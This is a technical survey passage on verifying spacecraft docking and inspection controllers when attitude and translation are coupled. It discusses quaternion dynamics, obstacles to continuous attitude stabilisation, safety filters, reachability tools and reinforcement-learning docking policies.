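The turn also points a forward-facing camera away from the chief. If the last velocity estimate was wrong by 1 cm/s, the position estimate is off by about 1.8 m when the turn ends.

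Thrusters on both sides of the spacecraft remove the delay. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* models a deputy with six thrusters, one for each direction along each body axis. The available forces form a cube that turns with the body and extends 1 N from its center along each axis, so the deputy can push with 1 N in any direction, whatever its orientation. The speed-limit proof therefore still holds at every instant. Turning while a command is held adds a small error. At 2° per second, full thrust on one axis adds 0.0015 m/s of sideways velocity in one second.

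### Ports that move with the body

If c is the vector from the deputy's centre of mass to its docking port, and the body rotates at ω, the port's velocity is

v_port = v + ω × c

If the docking port is 1.5 m from the centre of mass, a rotation of 1° per second moves the port at 0.026 m/s relative to the centre of mass. For a port off to one side, this motion can add directly to the closing speed, so a deputy whose centre of mass stays within a limit of 0.2 m/s may make contact at 0.226 m/s. If the port is on the nose, the motion is sideways. In Breeden and Panagou's docking example, the permitted contact speeds span only 0.05 m/s, so this rotation could use up half the range. A pointing error of 1° also shifts the port by 2.6 cm, nearly all of their 3 cm tolerance.

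When the chief tumbles, its port moves too. To stay in front of a port circling at a rate Ω, the deputy has to fly at Ω times its distance from the chief. At 0.08 radians per second, or 4.6° per second, the benchmark's speed limit allows this only within 2.6 m of the chief, although the thrusters could keep the deputy on the circle out to about 13 m. It would be better to limit the speed relative to the port. Meinert and colleagues, whose example uses this tumbling rate, avoid the circling by approaching along the chief's spin axis.

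*Reachability Analysis of Planar Spacecraft Docking with Rotating Body in Close Proximity* (Zagaris and Romano, 2018) computes the starting states from which a spacecraft can dock with a rotating body. Faster rotation and weaker thrusters generally made docking harder or impossible, though faster rotation sometimes helped.

### The coupled equations

With rotation included, the deputy's motion follows three equations:

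r̈ = (CW acceleration) + R(q)F/m

q̇ = ½Ξ(q)ω

Jω̇ = τ − ω × Jω

In the first equation, F is the thrust along the body's axes, and the matrix R(q) rotates it into Hill's frame. The orientation q is a unit *quaternion*, four numbers whose squares add up to 1. The second equation describes how q changes as the body rotates, where Ξ(q) is a matrix built from the entries of q. The third is Euler's equation for a rigid body, where J is the inertia matrix and τ is the torque.

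Strictly, the second equation should use the rotation rate relative to Hill's frame, which turns at 0.06° per second. *Translational and rotational relative dynamics modeling and its use in spacecraft rendezvous*, by Castroviejo-Fernandez, Ambrosino and colleagues, accounts for the frame's rotation, the port's offset and the chief's own rotation.

Adding attitude raises the number of state variables in planar docking from four to six. In three dimensions, the number rises from six to 12 if three angles describe the orientation. Any set of three angles becomes singular at some orientations, so most models use quaternions and have 13 state variables.

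The product R(q)F makes the plant nonlinear. If two deputies at the same position face opposite ways and fire the same thruster, they accelerate in opposite directions, so a single one-step matrix cannot describe both. *Approximate Log-linear Dynamics for Thrusting Spacecraft on SE2(3)* (2025) points out that the usual linearised models of relative motion do not explicitly show this coupling between attitude and translation.

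A linear model is still possible near the final docking orientation. Castroviejo-Fernandez and colleagues derive one with constant coefficients for a chief that does not turn in Hill's frame. If the chief turns at a constant rate, the coefficients repeat with each turn. At 1° per second and with one-second steps, a verifier would need 360 pairs of matrices, one for each step of a full turn. Castroviejo-Fernandez and colleagues tested their controller only on the linear model, so their simulations do not measure the linearisation error.

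A coasting deputy's path is still easy to calculate because it does not depend on the deputy's orientation. In *Spacecraft Relative Motion with Respect to a Spinning Chief Body Frame*, Ghedira and Schaub (2025) rotate the CW solution into axes fixed to the chief, where the chief's keep-out zones are stationary. In these axes, the closed ellipses become looping curves, like the path of a point on a rolling wheel.

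### Why a continuous policy cannot settle every orientation

A torque law that varies continuously with orientation cannot bring a deputy to rest at a chosen attitude from every starting orientation, however strong its actuators are. If the deputy turns about one axis, its possible orientations form a circle. To bring it to rest at 0°, the law must push clockwise on one side of 0° and anticlockwise on the other. Because the torque varies continuously, it must also be zero somewhere else on the circle, and a deputy at rest there stays there.

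*A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion* (Bhat and Bernstein, 2000) proves this for mechanical systems with rotational freedom, including a spacecraft in three dimensions. If such a law existed, the motion would continuously shrink the whole set of orientations to a single point, which is impossible for a circle or the set of all rotations. The argument also applies when the deputy holds each command for a second, because its state at the end of the second depends continuously on its state at the start.

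A controller can appear to avoid the problem by counting full turns. But if it drives the total angle to zero, it treats 720° as far from the goal, even though the deputy already faces the right way. The deputy then makes at least two full turns before stopping in the orientation it started in, an effect called *unwinding*. Quaternions can also cause unwinding, because q and −q describe the same orientation.

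The survey *Attitude Control of Rigid Bodies* (2022) describes a common remedy, a switch that selects the direction of turn and changes only when the error passes a margin. A wide margin keeps sensor noise from flipping the switch repeatedly but makes some turns longer than necessary. Because the switch makes the controller discontinuous, the theorem no longer applies, but a proof has to cover both settings and every change between them.

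Networks with tanh or ReLU neurons are continuous, so the theorem applies to any such policy that receives the orientation as a rotation matrix. No certificate can show that the policy brings the deputy from every orientation into a small range around the target and keeps it there. Docking may not require this, because the run ends at contact. A policy that always turned the same way could still reach the docking orientation from any starting orientation, although it would sometimes make nearly a full turn. Designers can also restrict the starting orientations.

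### What changes for each kind of proof

Attitude dependence weakens barrier functions least when the deputy has thrusters facing in every direction. For a known orientation, the barrier condition is still linear in the thrust, so a quadratic program can find the safe command closest to the controller's.

With one main thruster, torque affects the speed only by turning the spacecraft, so torque first appears in the third derivative of the speed limit. The barrier then has to allow time for turning, as the lower speed limit above does. Pointing rules can also conflict with braking. If the camera faces forward and the thruster is at the back, the spacecraft has to turn around to brake, which violates a rule that keeps the camera on the chief.

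A reachability tool has to enclose the product of thrust and orientation. If the orientation is uncertain by ±10°, a 1 N push has an uncertain sideways component of up to 0.17 N. In one second this adds 0.014 m/s of velocity uncertainty, twice the margin in the verification competition's worst docking start. (The competition's attitude task involves rotation alone, for 3 seconds and from a tiny set of starts.)

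Zagaris and Romano (2018), in *Applied Reachability Analysis for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Docking with a Tumbling Object*, likewise find that the coupled motion is difficult for existing tools. They make it more tractable by considering a chief that spins about the normal to its orbit.

Another approach puts the rotation into the constraints. *Reachability-Based Safe-Start Regions for Approach to a Tumbling Target* (Iskender, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach corridor as a flat-sided region that turns with the chief. The position constraints are linear at each time step but change from one step to the next.

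The rotation matrix multiplies the policy's output by functions of the state, so the next state is no longer piecewise linear, as Marabou requires for verifying learned certificates. A verifier would have to bound those products or treat the orientation error as a disturbance. None of the verified neural certificates for docking described earlier includes orientation.

### Filters for position and attitude

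The inspection deputy with six thrusters starts 50 to 100 m from the chief and must photograph nearly all of the chief's sunlit surface as the Sun's direction changes. The policy acts every 10 seconds, while a single quadratic program chooses thrust and torque together every second, subject to nine kinds of constraint. These include a safe distance, a speed limit with slope 7.5n instead of 2n, a rotation limit of 2° per second, a minimum angle between the camera and the Sun, and limits on temperature and battery charge.

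The researchers trained ten policies with the filter and ten without it, then tested each on 100 cases under the same conditions as in training. Deputies without the filter broke at least one rule in 4.7% of time steps, mostly the speed limit. Deputies with the filter did so in 0.2% of time steps, and none came too close to the chief or pointed its camera too near the Sun. They used 15.9 m/s of delta-v, compared with 10.9 m/s for those without the filter.

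The remaining violations come from conflicts between rules. To keep the program solvable, the filter can relax any rule except the safe distance, though the optimisation heavily penalises this. The filtered deputies occasionally exceeded the 5 m/s limit on a velocity component, while the unfiltered ones never did. There is no proof that all the rules can hold at once. The safe-distance rule has better support because the deputy can brake in any orientation, so the stopping-distance argument still applies, apart from the one-second hold.

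Meinert and colleagues use three filters, which correct the force, the torque and the commands to a seven-joint robotic arm, in that order. Each filter passes its safe command to the next, which can then treat the effect of that command as known. They simulated 100 captures in Basilisk, an astrodynamics simulator, with the chief tumbling at up to 0.15 radians per second. The spacecraft kept the grasping point within 5° of its line of sight in every run.

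The filters do not account for the arm pushing back on the spacecraft. During grasping, the error in matching the chief's rotation peaked at about 0.045 radians per second, which is about 0.07 m/s at 1.5 m from the axis. A complete proof would need a bound on this effect, which Meinert and colleagues do not derive.

As printed, the first filter can also allow more force than a thruster can supply. It limits the force to 7 N along each of Hill's axes and only then converts it to the body's axes. A command of 7 N on two axes produces 9.9 N along the diagonal, and if a body axis points that way, its thruster can supply only 7 N of that. Limiting the total force to 7 N would avoid this.

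### Learned docking policies

Learned policies have docked and captured targets with full rotation in simulation. The table shows three of them, each tested from randomised starts.

| Task | What the network commands | Orbital motion in the model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo docking | Force and torque | None | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| CubeSat docking | Force only | CW in training, nonlinear in tests | 99.9–100% |
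| Capturing and stopping a tumbling object | Force, torque and two arms | None | 99.5% of 1,000 |

The Apollo policy comes from *Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning* (Oestreich, Linares and Gondhalekar, 2020). The spacecraft starts about 20 m away, facing within 20° of directly backwards, and has to turn round and dock. The policy commands force along the chief's axes, with the same limits in every orientation, so the model leaves out the effect of orientation on available thrust. Orientation matters only through its effect on the port, which is 4.5 m from the centre of mass. In the standard case, the policy used eight times as much torque effort as the trajectory with the least control effort. The paper states that nothing explicitly guarantees that the policy avoids collisions.

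In the CubeSat task, a conventional controller handles the attitude. Stoisa, Paganelli Azza and colleagues (2024), in *Neural-based Control for CubeSat Docking Maneuvers*, trained the network on the CW equations and tested it in 42, a NASA simulator with nonlinear orbital motion. The tests place both docking ports at the centres of mass, so pointing errors do not shift the ports sideways. The sideways error at docking must be below 5 mm, and with a port 15 cm from the centre of mass, a pointing error of 1.9° would alone shift the port by about that much.

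Whether to use one network or several seems to depend on the task. Tammam (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Satellite Guidance and Control*, compared separate networks for translation and rotation with a single network for both. Over 100 trials of a CubeSat approach, the separate networks were more accurate and used less control effort. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling*, use a single network for capture because they consider the handover between separate controllers the most fragile moment. The two choices are compatible because translation and rotation affect each other weakly in free flight and strongly during contact.

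These results come from simulations, apart from some hardware tests in Tammam's thesis, and none of the policies has a docking proof. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues do guarantee by design that the network cannot use the arm to pull in a distant target, because a distance-dependent factor suppresses the arm commands when the target is far away.

### Proving translation and attitude separately

It may be possible to verify translation and attitude in two separate proofs instead of one proof in 13 variables. The translation proof can assume a maximum pointing error and treat the resulting thrust error as a disturbance, while the attitude proof can assume a maximum disturbing torque. If each proof establishes what the other assumes, together they cover the spacecraft's full motion.

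The translational dynamics leave a lot of room for pointing error. Wang, Wu and Singh's best docking certificate tolerates a velocity error of 0.0172 m/s per step. For a planar deputy that keeps its thrusters aligned with Hill's axes, this covers a pointing error of about 11° at full thrust, if there are no other sources of error.

Attitude control can have a much smaller margin. The inspection deputy's reaction wheels, which turn it by speeding up or slowing down, provide at most 0.001 N·m of torque about each axis. The model assumes that every thruster pushes through the centre of mass. If the thrust from a 1 N thruster misses that point by 1 mm, it produces as much torque as a wheel can counter. With a larger offset, no attitude controller using only the wheels could hold the deputy steady at sustained full thrust.

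Capping the thrust limits the disturbing torque, whatever the policy commands. If the offset is at most 1 mm and the deputy limits its total thrust to 0.5 N, the disturbing torque is at most half of what a wheel can provide. If an attitude proof shows that the wheel's remaining torque keeps the pointing error below 5°, the resulting error in acceleration is at most 0.0036 m/s². The deputy then needs up to 0.0048 m/s² of braking to stay within the speed limit at 100 m, and it has 0.042 m/s², nearly nine times as much. The argument is not circular because the torque bound depends only on the thrust cap and the offset.

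Bounding the errors is harder when pointing error and thrust each increase the other. Suppose each degree of pointing error leads to 0.1 N of corrective thrust, and each 0.1 N turns the deputy by another half degree. An initial error of 1° then grows to at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2°. If each 0.1 N instead added 1.2°, the sum would grow without limit and give no finite bound. In general, the thrust per degree of error multiplied by the degrees of error added per newton must be below 1.

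Both errors must also start within their bounds, and each proof may use the other's bound only up to the current step when showing that its own bound holds at the next step. If each proof assumes that the other's bound always holds, the reasoning is circular and establishes neither bound.

The coupling can also get stronger as the deputy approaches. A deputy moving sideways at 0.2 m/s, 5.7 m from the chief, has to turn at 2° per second to keep its camera on the chief. This is the inspection task's rotation limit, so the deputy would exceed it at the same speed any closer. The translation proof therefore has to include a limit on sideways speed that decreases as the deputy gets closer. Otherwise, the attitude proof will rest on an assumption that fails just before docking.

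In some designs, no choice of bounds is enough. For example, the deputy with one thruster at the back and a camera at the front might be allowed to look away from the chief only when it is flying slowly. If it is flying fast, it must turn to slow down, but it may not turn until it has slowed down. A second camera at the back would solve this, as would a thruster that can brake while the deputy faces the chief.
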